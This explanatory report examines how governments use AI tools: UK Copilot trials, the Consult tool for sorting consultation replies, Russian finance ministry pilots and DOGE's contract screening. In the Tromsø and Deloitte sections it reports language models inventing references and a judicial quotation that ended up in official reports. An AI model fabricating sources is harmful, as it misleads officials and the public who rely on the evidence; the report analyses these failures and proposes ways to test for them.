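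This is unsurprising, because summaries can leave out important details. A minister needs to know, for example, that the Treasury opposes an option and that the lawyers would accept it with one change. A fluent summary could reduce this to officials having "raised some concerns", which is not exactly false but omits both the Treasury's opposition and the lawyers' condition. The same problem arises on a larger scale when departments use AI to sort thousands of consultation responses. None of the evaluations had experts mark real advice to ministers, so the evidence here is policy staff's accounts of their own experience.

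For some users, their own experience is the right thing to measure, because they are the best judges of benefits that timing tasks would miss. Neurodivergent staff at the Department for Business and Trade were more satisfied than others and more likely to recommend Copilot. A user with a hearing disability said that meetings had required constant concentration, and that with Copilot they could relax and still contribute. A department could reasonably keep licences for these staff even if it decided that the case for giving Copilot to staff generally was unproven.

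### Ministers and Parliament

The government presented the 26-minute saving as settled. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in a press release that AI tools were saving civil servants time every day, and that this meant they could focus on faster and more personalised support. The trial provided no evidence that the saved time went towards such support, because Government Digital Service couldn't identify how people had spent it. Some interviewees at Business and Trade used theirs for strategic work, and others for training or a walk at lunchtime.

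Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public spending gives value for money, was less impressed. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said in October 2025 that civil servants would not become "magically more productive" just because the government bought AI platforms, as reported in City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*. The committee's inquiry concerned the operational delivery profession, the 290,000 officials who mostly serve the public directly, according to WiredGov's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (2025). The Work and Pensions trial gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in jobcentres, so it provides little evidence about them.

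Clifton-Brown wanted better training, and the trials offer some support for that. Business and Trade staff who had taught themselves for at least two hours were more satisfied with Copilot, while the department's training sessions made little difference. But people who already liked the tool may have chosen to spend longer learning it. Mian (2026), the top official at the technology ministry, told the committee in a letter of 14 July that the government was addressing skills through a programme of workforce reform, leadership accountability and performance management.

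The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (December 2025) found that departments lacked a detailed understanding of what individual services cost. The committee's most useful proposal for evaluators was to properly record how civil servants spend their time. With such records from before and after a rollout, evaluators would not have to guess how long tasks such as writing an email used to take. Early in 2026, Clifton-Brown wrote to the government that its digital roadmap was "short on detail" about how and when its initiatives would raise productivity.

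Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further. Its *Rewiring the state* (2026) named hype as a barrier to digital reform and criticised a projected saving of £45 billion a year from digitisation. It argued that such claims damage the government's credibility and demoralise civil servants. In October the government replied that its financial systems didn't allow it to publish annual figures for spending on digital transformation, according to the committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government will therefore have trouble comparing the savings with the cost, even if somebody measures the savings properly.

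The Australian Treasury estimated that a Copilot licence would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week of a mid-level official's time for more valuable work, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. The British claim of 26 minutes a day is ten times that over a five-day week. Pay and prices differ between the two countries, but the licence might still be worth buying even if the British self-reports are badly inflated.

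Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, a feature from July 2026, quotes a critic who says that good evidence that the benefits justify the cost is still lacking, and that free tools can do largely the same job. A department may therefore need to compare Copilot with a cheaper assistant rather than with no assistant. The 13-minute threshold also leaves out the harm from mistakes. If Copilot saves an official two hours a week but leads them to send a minister one wrong figure a year, whether it is worth the price depends on what the minister does with that figure.

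## Evidence for policy recommendations: sorted consultations and invented sources

Officials can trace a wrong figure in a minister's briefing if they know which document it came from. Some officials now use language models to assemble the evidence by sorting the public's replies to a consultation or summarising research. The British government has compared its tool for sorting replies with human readers. In 2025, a municipal report in Tromsø, Norway, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government both turned out to cite works that did not exist.

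### How Consult sorts replies

The British government holds about 600 public consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 replies. Officials usually read a sample to draw up a list of themes, then read every reply and record which themes it mentions. Consult, a tool built by the government's AI incubator, drafts both the list and the record. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), which the incubator published itself, describes the tool's first live test.

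The test used a Scottish consultation on licensing non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox injections. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations replied. For each question, Consult grouped the answers by topic and proposed a list of themes, with example answers. It also kept the longer list it had before merging similar themes. Four Scottish officials reviewed the lists and could ask for themes to be merged, split, renamed or added. An engineer made the changes, and the officials and engineer repeated this process until everybody approved. The officials split one theme, about people protected by equality law, into a separate theme for each protected characteristic.

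A language model then read every answer and assigned it one or more of the approved themes. It could also assign "Other", for a reason missing from the list, or "No Reason Given". Six officials divided the answers among themselves. Each official saw one answer at a time, with Consult's themes already ticked, and changed the ticks if necessary.

### Agreement with human reviewers

The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. Many of the others were partly right, so the evaluation also uses the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept. Recall is the share of the reviewer's final themes that Consult had found. Then

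F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Consult assigned the theme "training" to an answer and the reviewer added "age limits". Precision is 1, because the reviewer kept Consult's only theme, and recall is 0.5, so F1 is about 0.67. Consult's average F1 was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Human reviewers also disagree about themes. In an earlier evaluation of Consult, comparing two reviewers' choices gave an F1 score of 0.81, and they chose exactly the same themes for 62% of answers. Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult differs from a reviewer about as much as one reviewer differs from another. The figures are close, but they come from different consultations. The Scottish reviewers were also correcting Consult's answers rather than writing their own, which probably made their choices more like the tool's. Consult still scored slightly lower than the two earlier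 reviewers, even though its test was easier than theirs if they worked separately.

The Scottish officials clearly did check the themes, since they changed them for 40% of answers and took longer over long answers. The median check took 23 seconds. Answers that took 20 to 30 seconds to check had 48 words on average, which take about 12 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves about the same time to look at a list of 10 to 18 themes, which is enough to see whether the ticked ones fit but hardly enough to consider each of the others. Even so, the officials added themes 1,671 times and removed them only 763 times. Consult's main fault was therefore leaving themes out, and it probably missed more than the officials found, because a missing tick is harder to notice than a wrong one.

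A reviewer who sees the tool's labels first can correct them but can't provide an independent measure of the tool's accuracy. To get one, the incubator could show reviewers a random share of answers with no boxes ticked. If their themes differed more from Consult's on those answers than on the rest, the ticks had been influencing them. The incubator could also plant wrong labels, as the Los Angeles researchers planted wrong suggestions, and count how many the reviewers fail to correct. It plans to have two reviewers read each answer, which would help most if at least one of them started with no boxes ticked.

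The 23 seconds also exclude the work of approving the themes, which officials found so demanding that the evaluation calls the process unsustainable for future consultations. Drawing up themes without Consult is hard work too, so the tool may still have saved time overall. Officials thought it did, but the evaluation had no comparison group to test their impression.

### What happens to minority views

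Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes matters more for policy than the exact counts, and that the reviewers' corrections barely changed that order. Their example is a question with ten themes, whose top three they say "remain unchanged". The same three themes stayed at the top, but the first two changed places. Consult counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, and the corrections changed these to 250 and 329, so a minister reading the uncorrected results would have been told the wrong main concern.

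The published corrections for this question also let readers calculate how much Consult missed. It found 83% of the mentions of the three most common themes, but only 69% of the mentions of the other seven. Reviewers counted ten mentions of the rarest theme, of which Consult had found five. The counts are small and come from a single question, but the evaluators considered Consult's performance on that question particularly good.

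The evaluation compared the rankings of themes on six questions. On four of them, one theme moved four or five places, which could drop it from a summary that lists only the top five.

Consult did worst on views that fit no theme. It used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded no reason where the reviewer saw one. Some of the differences came from the reviewers, who sometimes used "Other" for negative comments in general or overlooked a theme already on the list.

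The officials also contributed to the problem. When they went back to these answers, they often found that Consult's original long list had themes covering them, which were lost when the list was shortened and edited. They concluded that they should have trusted the tool's themes more and changed them less. That seems right for the lost themes, but splitting up the theme on equality law was useful because it let a minister see whether, say, disabled people and older people had different concerns.

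### From 2,000 replies to 50,000

Consult's next big test was sorting replies to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

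The tool did less of the work than this suggests. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, and about 96% came through four campaigns. It separately considered more than 4,000 of those, which were identical template letters or answers to a different survey. Its experts also individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. This was a sensible division of labour, because a regulator's detailed submission may contain evidence that a list of themes can't convey.

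The experts also cannot have checked every answer. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds per answer, they could have checked about 3,400 in 22 hours. The Independent Water Commission confirms that the evaluation used a sample.

On that sample, Consult scored an F1 of 0.79 against one group of human reviewers and 0.82 against another, which is a good result given that the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The press release also includes figures showing that Consult agreed with at least one group 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is weaker because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had one. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, Consult matched the average group at most 69% of the time.

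Each group agreed more with Consult than with the other group, perhaps because Consult applies the themes more consistently than people do and so falls between the two. But if both groups started from Consult's labels, as the Scottish reviewers did, seeing those labels could have produced the same pattern by making their choices more like Consult's. A test in which reviewers start from a blank list would distinguish these explanations.

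The answer matters because the UK government plans to use Consult on major consultations without anyone reviewing every response. Officials will instead use a dashboard to look at the themes and how the tool has sorted responses into them. The Scottish officials also wanted to check fewer answers, but only once they had more confidence in the sorting.

Checking a random sample of replies gives a good estimate of overall accuracy but does little to protect rare views. If ten people raise a concern, a random tenth of the replies will include about one of theirs, and nobody will notice that the tool misses half of the ten. Officials could instead focus their checks on replies marked "No Reason Given", where the Scottish reviewers found many of the missing reasons.

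### Three tests of a recommendation

Even perfect sorting only establishes what people wrote. When the Independent Water Commission asked for people's top priority for the water system, the most common theme among the 361 written answers under "other" was nationalisation, at 19%. That figure doesn't show whether nationalisation would clean up a river, or whether most of the public wants it.

A recommendation that cites research has to pass three tests. Suppose a report recommends closing small schools and cites a study to show that pupils learn more in large ones. The study has to exist, it has to support the report's claim about schools like the ones in question, and the evidence as a whole, including contrary studies and effects such as longer journeys, has to support closing the schools. A reader can use a library catalogue to check that the study exists, but checking the claim requires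 reading the study, and judging the recommendation requires looking for evidence that the report may not mention.

### Tromsø: sources added after the text

Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, was short of money and had falling numbers of children. In February 2025 its administration proposed closing eight schools and presented an evidence report with the plan, Tromsø kommune's *Ny barnehage- og skolestruktur* (2025). The plan followed the elected council's decision in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools.

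PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), a review that the municipality commissioned, describes how the evidence report was produced. A project leader from another department, an adviser on kindergartens and an adviser on schools did most of the writing. The original schools adviser left in September 2024, and a former head teacher was hired to take over. Several people told PwC that the project lacked expertise in schools, finance and writing. Members of the project group encouraged one another to use AI, mainly ChatGPT on private accounts, to lighten the writing.

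For the chapter on research, somebody asked ChatGPT to summarise an existing text about school size, and then asked it for sources. It inserted references into the same text, and PwC lists seven that were invented. These have plausible titles and the names of real Norwegian publishers and universities.

The municipality had several chances to catch the invented sources. Its AI policy, adopted that September, barred staff from assuming that AI text was correct, but nobody trained them in it. One person asked in a comment on the draft whether AI had generated the sources. The writers told PwC that they had started checking the reference list but hadn't finished, partly because the deadline had been moved two days earlier. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, and the project team presented them to heads of schools and other units the following Monday.

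Staff who train teachers at the University of Tromsø were preparing a reply to the consultation when they couldn't find several of the works cited in the report. They told journalists, and the local newspaper iTromsø published the story on 27 March. According to the newspaper's own account, *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), reporters searched library databases and the national register of research, and telephoned researchers cited in the report, who confirmed that the works and quotations did not exist.

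The newspaper also ran the references through an AI detector, which classified 9 of the 18 as AI-generated. This was much weaker evidence, because whether a chatbot wrote a reference doesn't show whether the source exists. An official could have looked up the 18 titles in a catalogue in an hour or two.

The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the case. Its education director, Kari Henriksen, resigned from the post and said a leader must take responsibility for errors in their area, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*. The chief executive left in the autumn. Giske and colleagues also link that departure to the AI affair, but by then the newspaper had revealed some 300 possibly unlawful contracts as well, so the invented sources were not the only reason.

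### Did the invented sources affect the proposal?

PwC concluded in June 2025 that they did not. The council had already chosen fewer and larger schools in 2021, so the administration would have proposed closures whatever the research chapter said. This argument is persuasive about the general direction but much less so about the choice of schools, because the council's decision didn't name any. The decision also required a systematic analysis that gave weight to teaching quality and to children's contact with others their age. PwC itself found it unclear what had been decisive for the proposed structure.

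Later evidence makes the conclusion harder to accept. The municipality at first refused to release its staff's conversations with ChatGPT. After months of appeals, the County Governor, who supervises municipalities for the state, ruled that freedom of information law covers chat logs. Giske and colleagues report that, in the several hundred pages of logs, the project leader asked ChatGPT not to quality-check the text and sources. The newspaper also reported that somebody had asked ChatGPT which schools could close. The question alone doesn't prove that the answer influenced the list. But PwC did not independently verify the interviews and documents it relied on, and ruling out an influence would require comparing ChatGPT's suggestions with the eight schools.

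If PwC is right, the finding is also unflattering, because an evidence report that could not have changed the proposal served to justify a decision rather than inform it. Writers have less reason to read research closely when it cannot affect the decision.

Tromsø kommune also used AI more honestly in the same report. It asked children what they thought about their schools, used AI to sort the replies into categories, much as Consult does, and disclosed this in the text. The report says that a clear majority of primary pupils preferred small schools, which went against the proposal. But it gives no number, so the council couldn't tell whether the majority was 55% or 90%, and readers had no measure of the sorting's accuracy like the F1 scores for Consult.

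### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The Australian case involved a large consultancy and more experienced authors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Among other things, Deloitte found that the system's rules were hard to trace back to the legislation. The department published the report in July 2025.

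Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written. It also cited reports that did not exist. It quoted a judge in a real case about "robodebt", the scheme through which an earlier government had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, but the judgment did not contain the quoted passage.

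In October the department published a corrected version without the quotation and the false references. It disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work, but did not attribute the errors to the model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte and the department said the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

Rudge pointed out that in places the new version had replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on a particular source. But he was reluctant to dismiss the whole report, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence about the penalty system. Even when a badly sourced report reaches a sound conclusion, its readers have to find the supporting evidence elsewhere, and in this case the department had already paid for that work.

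### Why working links are not enough

| Test | Tromsø | Deloitte | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Failed for seven works | Failed for a book and several reports | Look it up |
| The source says what the report claims | Failed for the same seven works | Failed for a real judgment with an invented quotation | Read the passage |
| The evidence as a whole supports the recommendation | Not shown, because the council had already set the direction | Possibly passed, thanks to evidence from elsewhere | Search for the relevant research, including contrary findings |

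A program that tests links would have caught most of the invented works. It would have accepted the citation of the robodebt judgment, because the case is real. It would also accept a report whose writers made their claims first and added real references later, and such a report may be no better supported by evidence than the original.

Inventing sources is also the fault that better software is most likely to reduce. An assistant that searches the web or a library before it writes has real documents to cite. In the same months, iTromsø's journalists loaded thousands of pages about the municipality's schools into a retrieval system of this kind. It put the most relevant passages first and gave references, so reporters could compare each answer with the original. For the evidence report, the text was written first and sources were requested afterwards.

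But a model can still misread a real source, as GPT-5.4 did with the Australian childcare rule. A similar mistake in a policy report would come with a working link and an accurate quotation. As invented sources become rarer, officials will probably be less inclined to open the real ones, which will make these errors easier to miss.

A department could measure how well a model handles the second test before relying on it. Experts would collect, say, 100 claims from past reports along with the passages cited for them, then alter half the claims so that the cited passages no longer supported them. They might change "was associated with" to "caused", or apply a finding about city schools to villages. The model, or an official using it, would then pick out the altered claims. The results should include false alarms as well as the errors caught.

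To test whether a model gathers evidence fairly, the department could give it a question that specialists have already answered in a systematic review, having decided in advance how to search and which studies to include. The department would then count the important studies the model missed and check whether they leaned in one direction. The review should be too recent for the model to have seen in training. The test should also include leading prompts, since an official in Tromsø might well have asked for research showing the benefits of larger schools. If the model returned only favourable studies, the council would have received a misleading account of the research, even if every study was genuine and accurately summarised.

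## Finance ministries: reviewing spending requests and forecasting revenue

Tromsø proposed closing schools partly because it was short of money, and would have had to find that money elsewhere to keep them open. Finance ministries face such choices for a whole country every year. Russia's finance ministry is trying out AI for checking other departments' spending requests and forecasting revenue. Its minister, Anton Siluanov, wants AI in full use across the ministry's main activities by the next budget cycle, according to *Антон Силуанов* (2026), a report in the magazine Эксперт on a planning session he chaired. Press reports from that autumn describe the purpose of the pilots but give no error rates.

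### From revenue forecast to budget law

A finance ministry usually starts by forecasting how much money the state will collect. It uses that forecast and a decision about borrowing to set a spending ceiling for each department. Departments then submit requests, the ministry's analysts review them, and ministers negotiate over whatever is still in dispute. Parliament then approves or amends the budget.

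In practice the steps overlap. Interfax's *Russian govt actively working on budget expenditures, revising previous decisions* (2026) reports that in March Siluanov described revisiting earlier spending decisions, which he called "zero-based budgeting". Under that method, officials must justify a programme's whole cost, not just the increase on last year. *Правительство внесло в Госдуму проект федерального бюджета на 2027–2029 годы* (Гордеев, 2026) reports that the government had sent the draft budget for 2027 to 2029 to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, by the end of September.

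An assistant could help at every step, but some of its output is much easier to check than the rest.

| Step | What an assistant could do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue forecast | Predict the receipts from each tax | Compare with actual receipts |
| Ceilings | Add up the limits and test them against the forecast | Repeat the addition; the split between departments has no answer key |
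| Requests | Draft the request and its costing | Compare the figures with the department's accounts |
| Review | Find missing documents, wrong sums and duplicates | Have experts read flagged and unflagged requests |
| Negotiation | Cost a compromise or suggest a sum | Repeat the costing; the suggested sum has no answer key |
| Approval | Answer legislators' questions about the bill | Compare with the text of the bill |

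Suppose a department wants to raise a child benefit by 500 roubles a month for two million children. Anybody can confirm that this costs 12 billion roubles a year. For a more complicated benefit, an analyst can use a rules engine, a program that contains the law as formulas. A language model that writes out the answer itself may make arithmetic errors. If it passes the numbers to a rules engine, the arithmetic will be reliable, but the model may still enter the wrong number, such as the number of families when the benefit is paid per child.

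Officials cannot calculate whether the 12 billion should go to roads instead. Alexander Novak, a deputy prime minister, said in May that the main task was to put the most effective spending first, such as projects for "technological leadership", according to Interfax (2026). To rank spending by effectiveness, somebody first has to decide how much a new technology is worth compared with a shorter wait for an operation. If an official asks a language model to rank the two, the reply will depend on a weighting that no minister chose and that the official may not notice.

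### What the Russian pilots do

The fullest description of the pilots is Olga Borisova's account of three projects, reported in *От тестов к практике* (Голубничая, 2026). Borisova teaches corporate finance at the Russian government's Financial University. The university is helping the ministry with one of the projects, so she is probably well informed, but she is not a neutral evaluator.

In one project, software makes the first check of the documents in departments' requests to create "target items", and a specialist makes the decisions in non-standard situations. In the Russian budget, a target item is a code that ties money to a particular programme and purpose. Much of the check therefore probably covers whether the paperwork is complete and the purpose fits the code, which is easier to verify than whether the programme deserves the money.

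If the software decides which situations are non-standard, an unusual request that looks ordinary may never get a specialist's full attention. Borisova doesn't explain who approves the standard requests or how closely they read them. The ministry is also drafting rules on responsibility for decisions made with AI, which could settle this.

Another project will analyse requests for extra money during the year. The software is meant to find measures that duplicate one another, compare proposals with existing programmes and look at their history. A language model is suited to finding duplicates because two departments may describe the same thing differently. One might ask for money for "digital skills for rural teachers" and another for "computer training in village schools", and a search for matching words would miss the overlap. However, two programmes with nearly identical descriptions may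 serve different people, so an analyst should compare the recipients before rejecting either one.

In the remaining project, on revenue forecasting, the ministry and university researchers are testing models meant to find an explainable relationship between economic factors and revenue. These sound more like statistical models than chatbots.

It is a little unclear how far the ministry has got with using AI for forecasting. On 1 October, Ведомости's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026) reported that the ministry's budget policy document for 2027 to 2029 includes a plan to introduce AI models into federal revenue forecasting. A month later, Эксперт quoted Nikolai Begchin, a deputy finance minister, as saying that AI was already in use for forecasting revenue and considering requests for target items. Both can be true if specialists are running the models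 alongside the usual forecast. Begchin's remark is not evidence that AI produced the revenue figures in the 2027 budget.

### Plans for the next cycle

The 2027 to 2029 draft is already with the Duma, so the next cycle will presumably prepare the 2028 budget during 2027. That leaves the ministry less than a year to move from pilots to full use.

Sber, Russia's largest bank, and Yandex, an internet company, both develop language models. At Siluanov's planning session, they showed tools for writing briefings, building forecasts, checking information, and comparing documents and contracts. Sber also described multi-agent systems for harder budget tasks, in which several AI programs each do part of the job and pass on their results. One might extract the figures from a request, another find the relevant law and a third calculate the cost. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and no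 step corrects an earlier mistake, the final answer will be right about 77% of the time. A step that checks the others would help, though less if it runs on the same model and tends to make the same mistakes.

Век's *Силуанов обсудил со Сбером и Яндексом внедрение ИИ в работу Минфина* (2026) reports that Siluanov called data security the main condition for adopting these tools and also asked for a measurable effect. The clearest target so far is Borisova's, for the ministry's internal paperwork, where an AI agent should cut the time to assign a document from seven minutes to two. This is a planned gain in speed and does not account for errors. If the agent sent one document in ten to the wrong department, rerouting those documents could easily cancel out the five minutes saved on each assignment.

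The ministry may also have fewer people to catch mistakes. Siluanov has said AI could reduce the number of public employees, according to Life.ru's *ИИ уже работает в Минфине* (2026). The ministry would be wise to measure how many errors its analysts catch before deciding how many it needs.

### Screening 1,000 requests

To illustrate what it should measure, suppose departments submit 1,000 requests, 50 of them faulty, and a tool flags 80% of the faulty requests and 10% of the sound ones.

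| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The analysts now have 135 requests to read instead of 1,000. But about 70% of the flags are false alarms, and if the analysts read only those 135, nobody will find the ten faulty requests that weren't flagged.

Whether the ministry catches more faults than before depends on the analysts. Suppose that when they read all 1,000 requests in a hurry, they spotted 70% of the faults, or 35. With the tool they can find at most 40, so they have to spot seven-eighths of those to match their old result. They might well manage it, because they have more than seven times as long for each request. But they might do worse, because after a week in which most flags turned out to be wrong, an analyst may start to dismiss them after a glance.

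A ministry could also have analysts read a random sample of the unflagged requests. Over several years this would give a good estimate of the tool's miss rate, but it would catch few of the faults in any one year. If analysts read 100 of the 865, they will find about one of the ten faulty requests on average, with a 29% chance of finding none. The ministry could estimate the miss rate sooner by mixing in old requests whose faults are already on record, then counting how many of them the software misses and how many of those the analysts also miss.

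The ministry should also measure how much money the tool's mistakes cost, because missing a single duplicated building programme could cost more than the tool will ever save, while missing ten requests with a wrong code may cost almost nothing. False alarms delay departments with sound requests and make them answer questions. They do more harm when officials use flags to cancel existing contracts or grants, since a false alarm can then stop work already under way.

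The tool's results could also get worse even if the software doesn't change. Departments will learn which requests it flags, and they can use language models to write requests that pass. Honest departments would attach the missing document, but others might reword an old proposal until it no longer resembles the programme it duplicates. A test from the first year would not detect this, so the ministry would have to repeat the test with new examples.

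### Scoring a revenue forecast

*Использование искусственного интеллекта в управлении госфинансами* (Фухс, 2025), a slide deck for a World Bank conference of ministers in Vienna, lists five questions about AI in public finance, including whether it improves performance at all. A ministry can answer that question most easily for revenue forecasts.

The Russian government expects federal revenue of 43.3 trillion roubles in 2027, rising to almost 48.4 trillion by 2029, according to ПРАЙМ's *Доходы федерального бюджета в 2027 году составят 43,3 триллиона рублей* (2026). An evaluator can calculate the error as

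(forecast − actual revenue) / actual revenue

If the state collects 41 trillion in 2027, the forecast will have been about 5.6% too high. Over several years, the average size of the errors shows how accurate the forecasts are, and the average with plus and minus signs kept shows whether they tend to be too high or too low. The ministry should then compare an AI model's record with that of its existing method and of a very simple forecast, such as last year's revenue adjusted for expected inflation.

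The budget deficit is a much worse test. TASS's *Russia’s federal budget deficit to total $45 bln in 2026* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the Russian government planned a deficit of 1.2% of GDP for 2027. A year later the plan for the same year was 2.2%, according to Сухоруков, in *Дефицит 2,2% ВВП, Urals по 50, выход на бюджетное правило*. The revenue forecast hardly changed. The spending and deficit in the 2025 plan imply revenue of about 42.8 trillion roubles for 2027, only about 1% below the new figure. Most of the change in the deficit must therefore have come from higher planned spending, which rose from 46 trillion to roughly 49 trillion roubles at the GDP implied by the earlier plan. A better revenue model would have done little to predict that increase, because it was mainly a government decision.

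Revenue forecasts also involve decisions. Novak told Vedomosti, in the interview quoted by Interfax, that the authorities had assumed fairly conservative oil export prices of $59 a barrel in 2026 and $50 from 2027 to 2029. He said the crisis in the Middle East was creating conditions for higher export revenue, but he didn't expect the effect to last. If oil sells for more than $50, revenue will probably exceed the forecast even if the ministry has modelled every tax perfectly.

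An evaluator can separate error in the oil price assumption from error in the rest of the forecast by running the model again with the actual oil price. Suppose a ministry forecasts revenue of 100 with oil at $50, and its model adds 0.4 for each extra dollar. Oil then averages $60 and revenue comes to 106. The model would have forecast 104 with the right price, so 4 of the 6 units of error came from the oil assumption and 2 from the rest of the forecast. Without this step, a ministry might replace a good tax model because the oil price assumption was wrong.

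The cautious oil price also complicates any comparison between AI and the official forecast. A shortfall forces a government to borrow or cut spending mid-year, while a surplus causes far less trouble, so officials have a good reason to aim low. Developers usually train a model to minimize errors in both directions. Such a model could be more accurate than the officials and still leave the government short of money in about half the years. The ministry could avoid this by recording its best estimate and its safety margin as separate numbers. It could then tell whether an official who lowered the model's forecast disagreed with the model or just wanted a larger margin.

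### How long a fair test takes

Full results for 2027 will not exist until early 2028, after the cycle in which Siluanov wants AI in full use. The ministry can test the model sooner by having it "forecast" past years, but it must give the model only the data officials had at the time, because statisticians often revise growth and trade figures later and the revised figures would give it an unfair advantage. If a language model's training text explains why revenue fell during the 2020 pandemic, its success in forecasting that year shows little about how it would handle the next shock.

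Annual totals also provide very few tests. If an AI model beats the official forecast in seven years out of ten, this may well be luck, because an AI model that was only as good as the official method would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Monthly receipts from each tax would provide many more comparisons, but the errors would be related, since a recession that reduces profit tax in March is likely to reduce it in April too.

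Regional governments could add to the evidence. ComNews' *В Ростовской области ИИ станет дополнительным инструментом при прогнозировании бюджета* (2026) reports that Rostov, a region in southern Russia, is developing a system with Sber to forecast company profits and tax receipts. It will combine tax, budget and statistical data to analyse the effect of many economic factors. The regional government describes it as an additional tool, so Rostov could keep its old forecast and compare the two every month. If other regions want the system, introducing it in a random order would make it possible to compare regions that have it with regions still waiting.

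The federal ministry's preference for explainable models makes sense for this work. If analysts can see that a forecast of value-added tax depends mostly on retail sales, they will know to adjust it when the government changes the tax rate, because the change alters the relationship between sales and revenue. But a bad forecast can also come with a plausible explanation, which may make analysts more willing to accept it, so the ministry should still judge the model by its forecast errors.

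The ministry can judge its analysts' use of the model in the same way, without planting any mistakes. An analyst writes down a forecast before seeing the model's, then submits a final one after seeing it. Say the analyst's first forecast is 94, the model's is 100 and the analyst's final one is 98. If revenue turns out to be 95, the first forecast was off by one point and the final one by three. One case proves nothing, but a few hundred monthly forecasts would show whether analysts defer to the model when it is wrong.

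Siluanov's description of AI as a source of a "second opinion" fits this procedure well, because an analyst who reads the model's forecast before making their own has no independent forecast to compare it with.

### Suggested sums and negotiation

The order matters even more when an assistant suggests how much a department should get, because no later figure will reveal a mistake. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment from the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Budget analysts know far more about their subject, which should make them harder to sway, but they also have more reason to take a number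 seriously when it comes from their ministry's software rather than a wheel.

Suppose a department asks for 100 million roubles, an analyst would have offered 80 million, and the assistant suggests 60 million. If the analyst moves halfway towards the suggestion, the offer becomes 70 million. This is an improvement if the assistant has detected padding that the analyst missed. If it has misread the request, the department loses 10 million. An assistant that undervalues a certain kind of programme would repeat the error in every request of that kind.

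The assistant's suggestion may also carry more weight in the negotiation than its accuracy justifies. An analyst who offers more than the suggested figure may have to explain why to a superior, but can justify accepting the figure by citing the software. If the department learns the figure, it will probably treat anything lower as unfair.

Developers would also have to decide what the assistant learns from. Past settlements are the obvious source, but they reflect ministers' bargaining skill as well as what programmes needed. If a department's requests had always been cut by a fifth, the assistant would suggest the same cut again, and the department would have good reason to ask for a quarter more than it needed. Training on past settlements would also work against zero-based budgeting, which is supposed to prevent budgets from being based on the previous year's.

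A finance ministry could test for anchoring before it lets an assistant suggest any sums. It would give analysts old requests and randomly show each analyst a suggestion 20% above or 20% below the sum finally agreed. For a request settled at 100 million roubles, the suggestions would be 120 million and 80 million. If analysts shown the higher suggestion offered 105 million on average and the others offered 95 million, the 40 million difference between the suggestions would have moved the average offer by 10 million. The ministry could then repeat the test with analysts who write down their own figure first, to measure how much this reduces the effect.

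## Spending cuts in the United States: contracts and grants flagged by language models

A false alarm about money already promised can do more harm than one about a new spending request, because it can end a contract or a research project rather than just take up some of a department's time. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created to cut spending and Elon Musk then led, used language models to look for cuts at two agencies. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), DOGE used a script that ran contracts through a model to identify ones the department could cancel. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars, museums and archives, a DOGE employee asked ChatGPT whether grants were related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

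Both agencies were working under an executive order of 26 February 2025, which required them to review their contracts and grants within 30 days and to end or change some "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

### A script written in two days

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined DOGE's team at VA on 17 March. ProPublica (2025), a nonprofit newsroom that obtained his code and the list of contracts it flagged, reports that he finished the first version of his script the next day, using AI to help write it. Lavingia recalls in *DOGE Days* that, until then, staff had found each contract's PDF, contacted the person responsible and worked out whether VA needed the contract. He told ProPublica that nobody could do this for 90,000 contracts in 30 days. VA puts the number at 76,000, which doesn't weaken his point.

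The script sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract to an older OpenAI model. ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, but in ordinary English it is closer to 1,700. The model first extracted details such as the supplier and the contract's value. It then read the same text again and labelled the contract "munchable", meaning that VA could cancel it, or not munchable. The script listed the results for VA staff.

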